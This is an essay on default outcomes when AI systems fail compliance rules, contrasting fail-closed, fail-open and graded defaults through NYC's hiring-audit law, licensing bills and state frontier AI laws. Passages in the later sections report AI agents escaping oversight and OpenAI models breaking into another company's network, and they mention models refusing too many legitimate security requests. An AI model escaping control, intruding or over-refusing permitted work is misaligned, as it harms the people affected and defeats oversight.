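# What should happen by default when an AI system fails a compliance requirement

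## What a default outcome is and how an AI system falls out of compliance

Anyone who runs an AI system may have to meet conditions for running it, such as holding a licence, passing a yearly audit, registering the system with an authority, reporting accidents, or having software check a permission before the system acts. People miss these conditions for both innocent and less innocent reasons. A regulator, a manager or a court may then take days or months to decide what to do, and in the meantime the system either keeps running or stops. The *default outcome* is what happens to a system after a compliance failure if nobody makes a further decision. Sometimes a legislator or an engineer has chosen this outcome, but often nobody has and the system keeps running.

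Under New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, an employer may use software to score job applicants only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates how often the software selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of these, or how highly it scores them, and compares the groups. The year starts on the day the auditor conducted the audit, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

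Suppose the audit's one-year limit runs out tonight, the auditor's backlog means the new audit is three weeks off, and several hundred applications are waiting. Only the age of the audit will have changed by tomorrow morning, not the software. The employer could switch the tool off and have recruiters read every application, let it run until the new audit is done, or keep using it to sort applications while a recruiter looks at every rejection.

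### Stopping, running, and running with limits

Early railway air brakes pushed compressed air down a pipe from the locomotive to the cars, where it pressed the brake shoes against the wheels. If a hose burst, the air escaped and the cars had no brakes. In George Westinghouse's later automatic brake, each car carries its own tank of compressed air, and pressure in the pipe holds the brakes off. When that pressure drops, a valve on each car lets air from the tank into the brake cylinder, so a burst hose stops the train.

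The automatic brake is *fail-closed*. Under a fail-closed default, an AI system stops, or the software refuses the action, until someone shows compliance. The older brake was *fail-open*, because the train kept rolling despite the fault. Under a fail-open default, the system keeps running, or the action goes ahead, while people deal with the failure. In the hiring case, the dispute is over whether the tool should need a current audit to keep running, as the train needs air pressure to keep moving.

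Even Westinghouse's emergency brakes can fail to engage, because they respond to a fast drop in pressure and a slow leak can empty the pipe without setting them off. That happened at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in 2013, when a parked oil train gradually lost its air, rolled into the town and killed 47 people. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) cites the International Atomic Energy Agency's point that a component is fail-safe only for a stated kind of failure and situation. Compliance defaults have the same limit. For example, a rule that stops a tool when its audit expires doesn't protect against a careless audit.

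The safe default for an electric door lock depends on which harm its designers are trying to prevent. *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020), a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) bulletin on the design of research buildings, describes two options. A "fail safe" lock leaves the door unlocked when the power fails, and a "fail secure" lock leaves it locked. An unlocked door is safer for people in a fire, but if the room holds dangerous pathogens, it also leaves them unsecured. At NIH, separate offices are responsible for fire safety and security, and designers have to coordinate with both.

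"Fail-safe" is a poor term for arguing about AI rules because it can describe opposite behaviors, such as a brake that stops a train and a lock that lets people through. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, gives the word two meanings, preventing damage to life and property and preventing a loss of security. He calls them "opposing design alternatives" and advises against using the word without a definition. "Fail-closed" and "fail-open" are plainer because they describe only whether the system keeps going, not whether that is good.

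Lock makers mostly avoid the dilemma by separating exit from entry. Most electromechanical locksets always let people out, even when the outside is locked, according to *Fail safe vs fail secure* (2012), an article on the door-hardware site iDigHardware. NIH likewise requires its biocontainment doors to fail secure and still let people escape.

Engineers can divide up an AI system in a similar way. In *restricted mode*, the system keeps operating but with fewer users, functions or powers. For example, a hiring tool may be allowed to sort applications but not reject them. The idea has several names in engineering. Shirey's glossary uses "fail-soft" for shutting down the non-essential functions that a failure affects, and Stolte and colleagues use "fail-degraded" for vehicles. Open Security Architecture, which reproduces security controls from the US standards institute NIST, lists a "safe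 mode". The organisation decides beforehand which conditions should trigger it and what the system may still do. Its intended uses include air traffic control and civilian space operations.

An overseer can also set a *graded default*, a preset sequence of limits and deadlines that tightens the longer a failure lasts or the more serious it is. The air brake works in a similar way, slowing the train gently after a small, controlled drop in pressure and applying full emergency force after a sudden one. For the hiring tool, the sequence might be human review of every rejection for the first two weeks, then no use on new vacancies, then shutdown after six weeks.

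All of this assumes there is an acceptable condition to put the system into, which engineers call a *safe state*. FAME's *Safe state* (2025), an entry in a European glossary for automated driving, follows the car-safety standard ISO 26262 in defining it as an operating mode, after a failure, without an unreasonable level of risk. Stolte and colleagues cite the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz's observation that the safe state is a condition of the thing being controlled, not of the computer controlling it. This matters for AI because whether switching off a hiring tool is safe for applicants depends on what the employer does instead, and a tired recruiter with several hundred applications may be no fairer than the tool. A safe state for an AI system therefore has to be one in which the system does little harm, including any harm caused by its absence.

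Some systems may not have such a state, or may not be able to reach it quickly. Even stopping a train can be dangerous, because if the front cars brake well before the rear ones, the cars run into each other and may derail. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* asks organisations to consider in advance whether being able to disable a service automatically conflicts with keeping it running during an incident. The possible responses it lists include shutdown, orderly degradation and a fallback to manual operation.

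### Missing paperwork and missing safety

*Formal non-compliance* means that a document, registration, mark, certificate or report is missing or faulty, however dangerous or safe the system is. An overdue audit is one example. *Substantive non-compliance* means that the system fails to provide the safety or rights protection the rule exists to secure, as when the hiring tool treats applicants unfairly.

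The EU's AI Act treats formal failures separately from systems that present a risk. The European Commission's *Article 83* lists formal failures, including a missing CE marking (the mark by which a maker declares that a product meets EU rules), a missing registration in the EU database and unavailable technical documentation. Other articles cover systems that present a risk. Judging by the headings in Mishcon de Reya's *Section 3*, one of these articles is about "Compliant AI Systems Which Present a Risk", so EU legislators evidently expected that a system could meet the formal requirements and still be dangerous.

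New York's bias audit law leaves an unusually wide gap between compliance and good results. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection confirms that the law doesn't require an employer to act on an audit suggesting that a tool disadvantages some group, although other laws against discrimination still apply. An employer can satisfy the audit law by publishing a summary of a recent audit and giving the required notices, even if the results are terrible. It falls out of compliance once the audit is more than a year old, whatever the results were.

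A missing document is evidence of danger only to the extent that dangerous systems miss the requirement more often than harmless ones do. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 10 in every 100 systems are dangerous, and that audits are overdue for 30% of the dangerous systems and 20% of the harmless ones. Then 3 dangerous systems and 18 harmless ones are overdue, so the chance that an overdue system is dangerous is 3 in 21, or about 14%, compared with 10% for all systems. Careful firms also lose forms and wait for slow auditors, so a formal failure on its own is only weak evidence of a substantive one.

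An overdue audit is stronger evidence of danger when compliance is easy and owners of dangerous systems have a reason to avoid it. If audits are overdue for 60% of the dangerous systems and only 5% of the harmless ones, the chance that an overdue system is dangerous rises to about 57%. An overseer who sees one overdue audit usually doesn't know whether this is such a case, and the missing audit would have been the most direct way to find out.

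Any default applied under this kind of uncertainty will stop some harmless systems and leave some dangerous ones running. In the first invented example, there are six harmless overdue systems for each dangerous one, so stopping them all is worthwhile only if leaving a dangerous system running does more than six times the harm of doing without a harmless one. In the second example, the threshold is 0.75 times. Both errors do more harm with each day that passes, so the speed of the eventual decision matters as well as the default. These calculations treat the mix of overdue systems as fixed, but owners may well change what they file or admit to once they know what the default will be.

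### Four kinds of failure and four questions

An AI system can fall out of compliance in many ways. Four of them cover most of the ground, and they differ in what the overseer knows when the default takes effect:

- A licence lapses, or the holder has applied for one and the authority hasn't decided. In the undecided case the owner may have done everything right.
- A system fails an audit, or nobody carries the audit out. A failed audit is a finding about the system, whereas a missing one leaves the overseer with no finding at all.
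- An incident report doesn't arrive. Someone had a duty to tell an authority about an accident or malfunction and kept quiet. To the authority this looks exactly like a month without incidents, so a default that depends on noticing the gap may never start.
- An AI agent attempts an action, and its permission is absent or nobody can check it. An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes actions through software tools and does not only produce text. A *permission system* is the software that decides whether to allow the action, refuse it or send it to a person. It may find no permission on record, or it may be unable to reach the server that holds the record. Either way it needs an answer at once, usually with no official anywhere near.

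For each of these, a default has to specify what triggers it, what happens to the system, who must act to change that, and how it ends.

For the New York employer the trigger is simply a date. The year runs out, and no official has to find anything wrong.

By law the employer may no longer use the tool, but nothing switches it off. Each day of use is a separate violation. The City of New York's *Automated Employment Decision Tools Penalty Schedule* sets the basic fine at $375 for a first violation, $1,350 for a second and $1,500 for any after that. If the city found out that the employer had run the tool every day for the three weeks until the new audit, the fines would total $7,875 with each day charged at the lowest rate, or $31,500 at the highest.

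The employer must get the audit done or stop using the tool. The company that sold the tool has no such duty. The city can enforce the requirement, and applicants can complain to it, but New York State's comptroller judged the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). WilmerHale, another law firm, reports in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) that the city's enforcement agency has since become more aggressive in general.

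The failure ends when an independent auditor completes a new audit and the employer publishes a summary. The city doesn't approve the auditor, and the audit doesn't have to show good results. Safety engineers are often stricter about this last step. Some of those Stolte and colleagues survey hold that a fail-safe system should leave its safe state only after an additional measure, such as an external reset.

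The rule is therefore fail-closed on paper but fail-open in practice, because the tool can keep running for a daily penalty. The same can happen with a licence or an incident report wherever the law orders a stop but no person or mechanism carries it out.

Views on what the default should be fall roughly into three groups. The fail-closed view is that the system should stop until its owner shows that it complies. The fail-open view is that it should keep running while the owner and the overseer deal with the breach. The graded view is that it should run under preset limits that tighten as the failure continues or proves more serious.

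## The case for stopping until compliance is shown

The clearest argument for a fail-closed default comes from computer security, and it depends on which mistakes people notice. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder list eight principles for controlling who can use what on a shared computer. One is "fail-safe defaults", by which they mean that the computer refuses access unless someone has given permission. They trace this principle to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965. The alternative is to let everyone in except the people on a list.

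People will make mistakes in writing either kind of list. Someone mistakenly left off the list of people to let in can't open the file and complains. But if a name is missing from the list of people to keep out, the wrong person can read the file and nobody may notice, because people don't normally try to open files they aren't supposed to have. Saltzer and Schroeder add that in a large system nobody will have thought properly about every file, and that it is safer to refuse access to the forgotten ones.

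The hiring tool with the overdue audit works the same way. An employer who has to stop using a good tool will complain to the regulator immediately. If an unfair tool keeps running, the applicants it wrongly rejects get the same email as other rejected applicants, so they have nothing to report. The overseer therefore hears about wrongful stops quickly but may never hear about wrongful permissions. If a wrongful stop lasts a week and a wrongful permission lasts a year, the permission does as much total harm even if it does only about a fiftieth as much per day.

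However, Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about files, where a refusal is usually a minor inconvenience. They treat revoking access while someone is using a file as a separate, harder problem. Letting the person finish may be unacceptable if the owner has just realized that the file is sensitive, but cutting them off at once "may severely disrupt the user". They give no general answer, and they describe their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. Their argument therefore fits a model awaiting release better than a hiring tool already in use.

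### Making silence expensive

A stop can also change what a developer tells the overseer. A *penalty default* is deliberately unattractive to the better-informed party, so that this party will disclose what it knows. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner (1989) introduced the idea in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts*, an article about what courts should do when a contract doesn't cover the point in dispute. They argued that courts should sometimes fill the gap with a term that one party would dislike, to give that party a reason to speak up beforehand. A common view at the time was that courts should use whatever term most parties would have wanted.

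One example is the English case of *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854). A mill in Gloucester stood idle with a broken crankshaft, and its owners sent the shaft away by carrier as a pattern for a new one. The carrier was late, so the mill stayed idle for several more days, and the owners sued for the lost profits. The court held that a carrier who didn't know about such unusual losses didn't have to pay for them.

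The miller knows how much a delay would cost and the carrier doesn't. If the carrier had to cover every loss, a miller with a lot at stake would keep quiet, since mentioning it might raise the price. Under the court's rule, that miller has to say so before the shaft leaves, and the carrier can then charge more or take more care. The rule works even if nobody thinks millers deserve to lose their profits.

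An AI developer knows more than anyone else about what data went into its system, how the system failed in testing and what its engineers worry about. Under a fail-open default, the system keeps running after it fails a requirement. An overseer who wants the developer's information has to work out what to ask for, request it and perhaps go to court, while the developer keeps earning money and has no reason to hurry. Under a fail-closed default, the system stops until the developer proves that it complies. Delay then costs the developer money, so it has a reason to produce the proof quickly.

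Suppose (with invented numbers again) that a system earns its developer $10 million a month and that proving compliance costs $2 million. If the system can't run without proof, the developer pays the $2 million and is still $8 million ahead after the first month. If it can, the developer saves $2 million by doing nothing. A fine changes this only if it is large and likely enough. With a one-in-ten chance of a $5 million fine, skipping the proof costs $500,000 on average, a quarter of what the proof costs.

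The default also affects how much an overseer can infer from a missing audit. In the first invented example in the previous section, 3 dangerous systems and 18 harmless ones were overdue. Suppose the threat of a stop leads owners of harmless systems to book their audits early, so that only 2 of the 18 are still overdue, along with all 3 dangerous systems. The chance that an overdue system is dangerous then rises from about 14% to 60%. A stop rule could therefore catch mostly dangerous systems a year after the overseer announces it, even if it would catch mostly harmless ones at first. This happens only if owners of harmless systems can get an audit in time, which slow auditors may prevent.

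Bradley Karkkainen's *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation* (2006) applied penalty defaults to pollution and conservation, where agencies often know too little to write good rules and companies have little reason to help them. California's Proposition 65, for example, requires a business to warn people before exposing them to a listed chemical unless it can show that the exposure poses no significant risk. This gives businesses a reason to find out what level is safe. But a warning sign is cheap, and many businesses, even parking garages, just put one up instead. A penalty default works only if accepting it costs a business more than producing the information.

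Stopping a commercial AI system would usually pass that test easily, but it would also hurt the system's users, who had nothing to disclose. In the mill case, the loss fell on the party that had kept quiet.

### Unlawful until justified

Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale (2024), in *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence*, would make the fail-closed default a general rule for high-risk AI. Under what they call unlawfulness by default, a developer would have to show that its system meets requirements for security, non-discrimination, accuracy, appropriateness and correctability before anyone could use it. They argue mainly that penalties after the fact have worked badly, because people harmed by AI systems often have little or no way to get redress. Their proposal would make a hiring tool unlawful until its developer had shown that it didn't discriminate, whereas New York's audit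 law doesn't require good results.

*Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues (2023), considers licensing for a narrower group, the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models. It gives three reasons why these models are hard to regulate: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and the abilities can spread quickly to other people. The third reason best supports stopping a model before release. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), nobody can recall the copies, so a later order to stop would achieve little. The paper treats licensing as one way to enforce safety standards, and giving a supervisory authority enforcement powers as another.

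*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts that OpenAI once openly advocated licensing for powerful models. The federal government later opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier AI. The limited agreement that existed centered on having developers adopt and publish safety frameworks, but publishing a framework doesn't by itself stop a model whose developer ignores it.

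Calls for stricter rules returned in 2026, after a summer of incidents in which AI agents escaped human oversight. In September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders, urging them to pass binding standards and require independent audits. In an essay published the same month, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, the Democratic senator Schiff (2026) argued that the law should require independent monitors inside AI companies. By early December, members of Congress had proposed three bills with quite different defaults.

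### Three bills and who loses if nobody acts

The same bill can be fail-closed if the developer does nothing and fail-open if the government does nothing, so it helps to check both cases.

Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says the bill would create a full licensing regime, in which no developer could release an advanced model without approval, and would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law. A model would stay unreleased if its developer didn't apply. It would also stay unreleased if the developer applied and the government did nothing, unless the law set a deadline after which silence counted as approval. In both cases the developer would lose, and so would anyone the model would have helped. The bill would write Saltzer and Schroeder's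 principle into law. It would also let an official hold back a model by not processing the application, whether from overwork or spite.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published the SAFE AI Act as a discussion draft on December 2, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues report that it would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

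A power to block releases is weaker than a requirement that the government approve them first. A developer that ignored the standards would be breaking the law. But if a model appeared to meet them and the Secretary did nothing, the release would presumably go ahead, and the public would bear the risk of anything the evaluators had missed. The draft's emergency powers are similar. In her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes them as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The government would first have to conclude that such a danger exists, rather than the developer having to prove that the model is safe.

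This matters more because the Secretary could issue emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. Until then, a dangerous model would keep running unless the Secretary stepped in. Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the current bills, which seems fair given how much it covers, but the MONITOR Act has the stricter default.

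*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that a separate group of Senate negotiators was also considering a draft that would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and let the company challenge the decision in federal court. Under that design, too, a model would be released if officials did nothing.

The third bill, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, is the closest to a pure penalty default. It would have the Department of Energy run a testing program for AI systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over material such as the code, training data and weights. Nobody could deploy such a system without meeting these duties, and violators would be fined at least $1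 million for each day of violation. The bill defines "deploy" to include selling or otherwise providing access, so the ban would seem to cover a model already on the market if its developer stopped cooperating.

The bill sets no standard that a system must meet before release. The department would give the developer a report on the risks it had found, and the developer could then release the system however bad the report was. A developer would lose the right to deploy only if it withheld information the department asked for. If the department never asked for anything, the release would go ahead and the public would bear the risk. The bill is therefore fail-closed when a developer conceals information but fail-open when a system is dangerous, much like New York's audit law. This fits the bill's stated purpose of giving Congress evidence. The department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent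 system of oversight, including licensing requirements.

Tying a ban to a program also creates a problem when the program isn't running. The department would have 90 days after enactment to set this one up, and it would close after seven years unless Congress renewed it, but the ban has no start or end date of its own. Under a literal reading, nobody could deploy a new frontier model before the program opened or after it closed, because there would be no program to take part in. A court might instead decide that nobody can have a duty to join a program that doesn't exist, which would leave the ban with no effect, though the drafters probably didn't intend either result.

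None of the three is law. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that its sponsors were still pressing for a vote a year later. At the time, House Speaker Mike Johnson was warning against smothering American innovation. Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs.

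### Whether a stop would really force disclosure

A stop may fail to force disclosure because the developer can't supply proof of compliance, the authority can't judge that proof, or nobody would notice if the system ran anyway.

It may be impossible to strictly prove that an AI system is safe. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a similar difficulty in computer security, where the aim is to prevent all unauthorized use. To show that a system does this, its designer has to show that they have anticipated every possible threat. A developer would face the same difficulty if it had to prove that its model would never help anyone build a weapon. If no proof could ever satisfy the authority, the penalty default would amount to a ban and produce no information.

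Safety claims about AI systems still rely entirely on evaluations that developers run themselves or buy from vendors they choose, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). A stop rule would increase demand for these evaluations without making them more independent.

Supporters can answer that legislators decide what counts as proof. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill requires only participation and access to materials, which any developer can provide. A law could also require specific tests by an assessor the developer doesn't choose. If a developer can't meet even a modest standard, supporters see that as a reason to withhold the model. Maloy said in the SAFE AI Act announcement that companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. This argument is convincing for a model nobody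 depends on yet, but less so for one a hospital already uses, because the hospital can't do the compliance work for the developer.

The authority has to be able to tell good evidence from bad. If it can't, it will either delay applications or approve them without proper scrutiny, and developers will learn to produce whatever paperwork gets approved fastest. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on a blueprint for federal oversight, argues that a requirement for evaluation before release would have real force only if CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for testing AI, had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier model.

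But the Institute for Security and Technology also counts only about five frontier labs. It suggests that with so few, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry built from scratch. The SAFE AI Act would use government evaluators, whereas the MONITOR Act relies on independent verification organisations.

A fail-closed default may also help the authority get the staff it needs. When a backlog keeps products off the market, companies have a reason to want more examiners, whereas under a fail-open default they benefit from a slow regulator. American drug companies, for example, can't sell a new drug without approval from the Food and Drug Administration, and in 1992 they accepted a law under which they pay fees to fund faster reviews.

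AI systems differ from each other most in whether violations can be detected. Saltzer and Schroeder's default works because of another of their principles, that the computer must check every attempt to use every file. Refusing permission doesn't stop someone who can get in without asking. A legal ban on its own has no such check, so it relies on catching people afterwards. Saltzer and Schroeder also considered catching computer intruders afterwards, but reported that designers rarely relied on this because a clever intruder can undo the damage and erase the record.

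A company can use a frontier model internally without anyone outside knowing, but it can hardly release one to the public in secret. The Hawley-Blumenthal ban covers only access outside the developer's custody, so a company that refused to cooperate could still run its model in-house, though it would owe the daily fine if the government found out. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before internal use as well, and the letter from ARI and its allies called for the same. Supporters can also point out that training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, which is hard to hide. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would have the Energy Department propose ways to monitor computing hardware and cloud services automatically.

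New York has far more employers than there are frontier labs, and a hiring tool runs on an ordinary office computer, so inspecting them all would be very expensive for the city. A stop would be more credible if the vendor built it into the software, so that the tool checked the date of its last audit and stopped scoring applicants once a year had passed. An employer can now keep using a tool after its audit lapses by doing nothing, but with this check it would have to enter a false date.

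## The case for letting the system run while the breach is dealt with

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before releasing a frontier model. The report must include the developer's web address, the model's release date and the languages the model supports (*California SB 53 September 2025*, in the AGORA database of AI laws, 2025). If a developer left out the languages, a strict fail-closed default would make the model unavailable to all its users until the developer corrected the report.

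Hardly anyone would want an AI system shut down for every breach. AI laws contain many small duties, and breaking one, such as missing an audit date, is usually weak evidence that the system is dangerous. The case for letting the system run is weaker when the missing item is a document that is easy to produce but awkward to publish. For example, SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and a developer that leaves out the summary may have something to hide.

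Stopping a system also hurts people who did nothing wrong, sometimes when they most need it. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into another company's network. That company had to investigate the attack with a Chinese model because American models refused too many of its requests, according to a letter from five senators (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). A legally required stop would leave a defender in the same position, although no regulator had ordered those refusals.

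Users who lose one model will often move to another, which may have less oversight. The senators feared that sudden restrictions would push customers toward Chinese models. They noted that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the US government suspended two Anthropic models in June. Share prices move for many reasons, so this is weak evidence, but the basic worry is sound. A regulator that stops a model over a late form may leave users less safe if they switch to a model that no regulator can inspect.

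Regulators are also slow, so a stop that lasts until an official decides may last for months, and the developer can't shorten it after submitting everything the official needs. Under a fail-open default, users can keep using the system during the delay, although the public is exposed to harm in that time if the system turns out to be dangerous.

Supporters of this approach also say that legislators don't yet know enough to write good stop rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, describes an "evidence dilemma": acting early may lock in bad policies, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious risks. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence, which the government can check. *Regulating the Frontier* (Bailey, 2026), an American Enterprise Institute report, calls mandated transparency the right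 starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Both arguments depend on someone being able to check what the companies publish, and Ziosi accepts that California needs to strengthen its capacity to do so.

Finally, a fine or a lawsuit can punish the developer without interrupting the service. The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that making people pay for harm afterwards works well when they know more than the regulator about the risks they run. It works badly when they couldn't pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. Frontier developers know more than their regulators, but they could cause more harm than they could pay for.

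### What the state laws do about a breach

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that take this approach, though only California's, SB 53, is in force. The main terms below come from SB 53 and from KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), which compares the three laws.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
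| Who can bring a case | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Maximum fine, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Ban on operating without a disclosure statement | No | Yes | Yes |

Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined for failing to publish a safety framework, failing to file a required document, making a false statement about its compliance or breaking its own framework. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The fine depends on how severe the violation is. The act has no cure period, and it doesn't let officials take the model off the market. A court might still order a stop under another law, since SB 53 leaves other legal remedies in place.

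SB 53 also requires smaller frontier developers to publish transparency reports and avoid misleading statements, but its fine applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that doesn't publish a report breaks the law without owing a penalty under it.

SB 53 has no cure period, but it gives large developers some flexibility. A developer may change its safety framework and has 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons. A false statement doesn't count as a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. The 30-day window seems to let a company change a commitment, release a model under the new version and explain the change a few weeks later.

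KPMG's comparison mentions no cure period in New York or Illinois either. Colorado's original AI act of 2024, which the state has since replaced, gave a company a defence in court if it found a violation through its own testing or review, fixed it, and otherwise followed a recognised framework for managing risk. This gave companies a reason to look for their own mistakes. A cure period that starts only when the regulator complains discourages this, because a company loses nothing by waiting for the complaint.

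New York and Illinois each have one rule that is fail-closed on paper. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as published by Public.Law, bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid their share of the state's costs. They must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes materially. Illinois has a similar ban and will publish a list of the developers that have filed. Its fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

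The strictest wording in these laws therefore applies to a routine document. The Illinois statement covers primary contacts and places of business, according to Hecht, Barron and Teo (2026) in *AI*, a monthly report from the law firm Mintz. A developer that files it but has no safety framework may keep operating and risk a fine. Large developers won't need a framework in Illinois until January 2028, a year after the rest of the law starts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The arrangement makes some sense, because anyone can see whether a company has filed a form, but people can argue for months over whether it has followed its own safety framework.

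### GPT-5.3-Codex

A dispute over compliance with SB 53, California's new AI safety law, began within weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the company's first model to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how OpenAI handles dangerous capabilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required special safeguards at that level and that OpenAI had released the model without them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that these safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

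OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and was relying on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment.

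The Midas Project answered that OpenAI couldn't show the model lacked this autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

Nolan reports that California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No enforcement action over the model had become public by early December, ten months later.

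The case supports the fail-open side in one respect. If the complaint alone had triggered a stop, programmers could have lost the model for ten months over a disputed sentence, and any campaign group or competitor could have stopped any other model by filing a complaint. A workable stop rule needs either a finding that a breach occurred or a trigger that nobody can dispute, such as a date.

But the case also shows how much fail-open rules favor the developer. OpenAI wrote the framework, decided what it meant and judged whether the model met the condition, and it could keep selling the model while others argued. In contract disputes, courts have long read ambiguous wording against the party that wrote it. California could apply the same rule to safety frameworks without interrupting any service. Developers would then have a reason to write clearly, much as the miller in *Hadley v Baxendale*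 had a reason to tell the carrier what he would lose from a delay.

The other difficulty is timing. OpenAI was already previewing GPT-5.6 in June, less than five months after it released GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a new allegation by the Midas Project in September that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control. Neither allegation has led to a public finding, so neither should be treated as proven. Still, if a case takes a year and a model is the company's best for only a few months, the developer will have had most of the benefit of any breach before a court rules.

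The Attorney General has acted more visibly on an incident that did harm. At the end of September he subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into the July break-in at the AI company Hugging Face (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state had said that the break-in fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). OpenAI then asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*).

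### Who can withhold permission

Anyone who can withhold permission can use that power to reward friends and punish enemies. Under a licensing law like the MONITOR Act, an official could do this just by leaving an application unprocessed, and a delay would be harder to appeal than a refusal. Under SB 53, an Attorney General who wants to hurt a company has to sue it in public and persuade a judge, and the company can sell its model in the meantime.

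Events in the summer of 2026 strengthened this argument. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary program for developers to give federal agencies access to advanced models for up to 30 days before a wider release. The order stated that it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, against Anthropic. The disclaimer didn't prevent this because it limited only what the order authorised.

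The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that licensing had arrived anyway. Its main evidence, apart from the action against Anthropic, is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 afterwards. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI may have agreed willingly, but it had just seen what could happen to a company that didn't agree.

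The Center for American Progress, a think tank strongly opposed to the administration, gives two hypothetical examples of how a president could abuse this power. The president could give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the Democratic National Committee, or hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. The think tank concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects that outsiders couldn't tell whether it was, because the administration hadn't published the framework it was applying.

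In their letter of August 3, the senators made a similar complaint in milder terms. They called the restrictions "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable" and asked the administration to state its standards, name the officials responsible, give its deadlines for decisions and explain how to appeal. Four months later, one of the five signatories, Adam Schiff, proposed the MONITOR Act, the strictest of the licensing bills. His bill was consistent with the letter, in which the senators had argued that a proper process needed a law passed by Congress.

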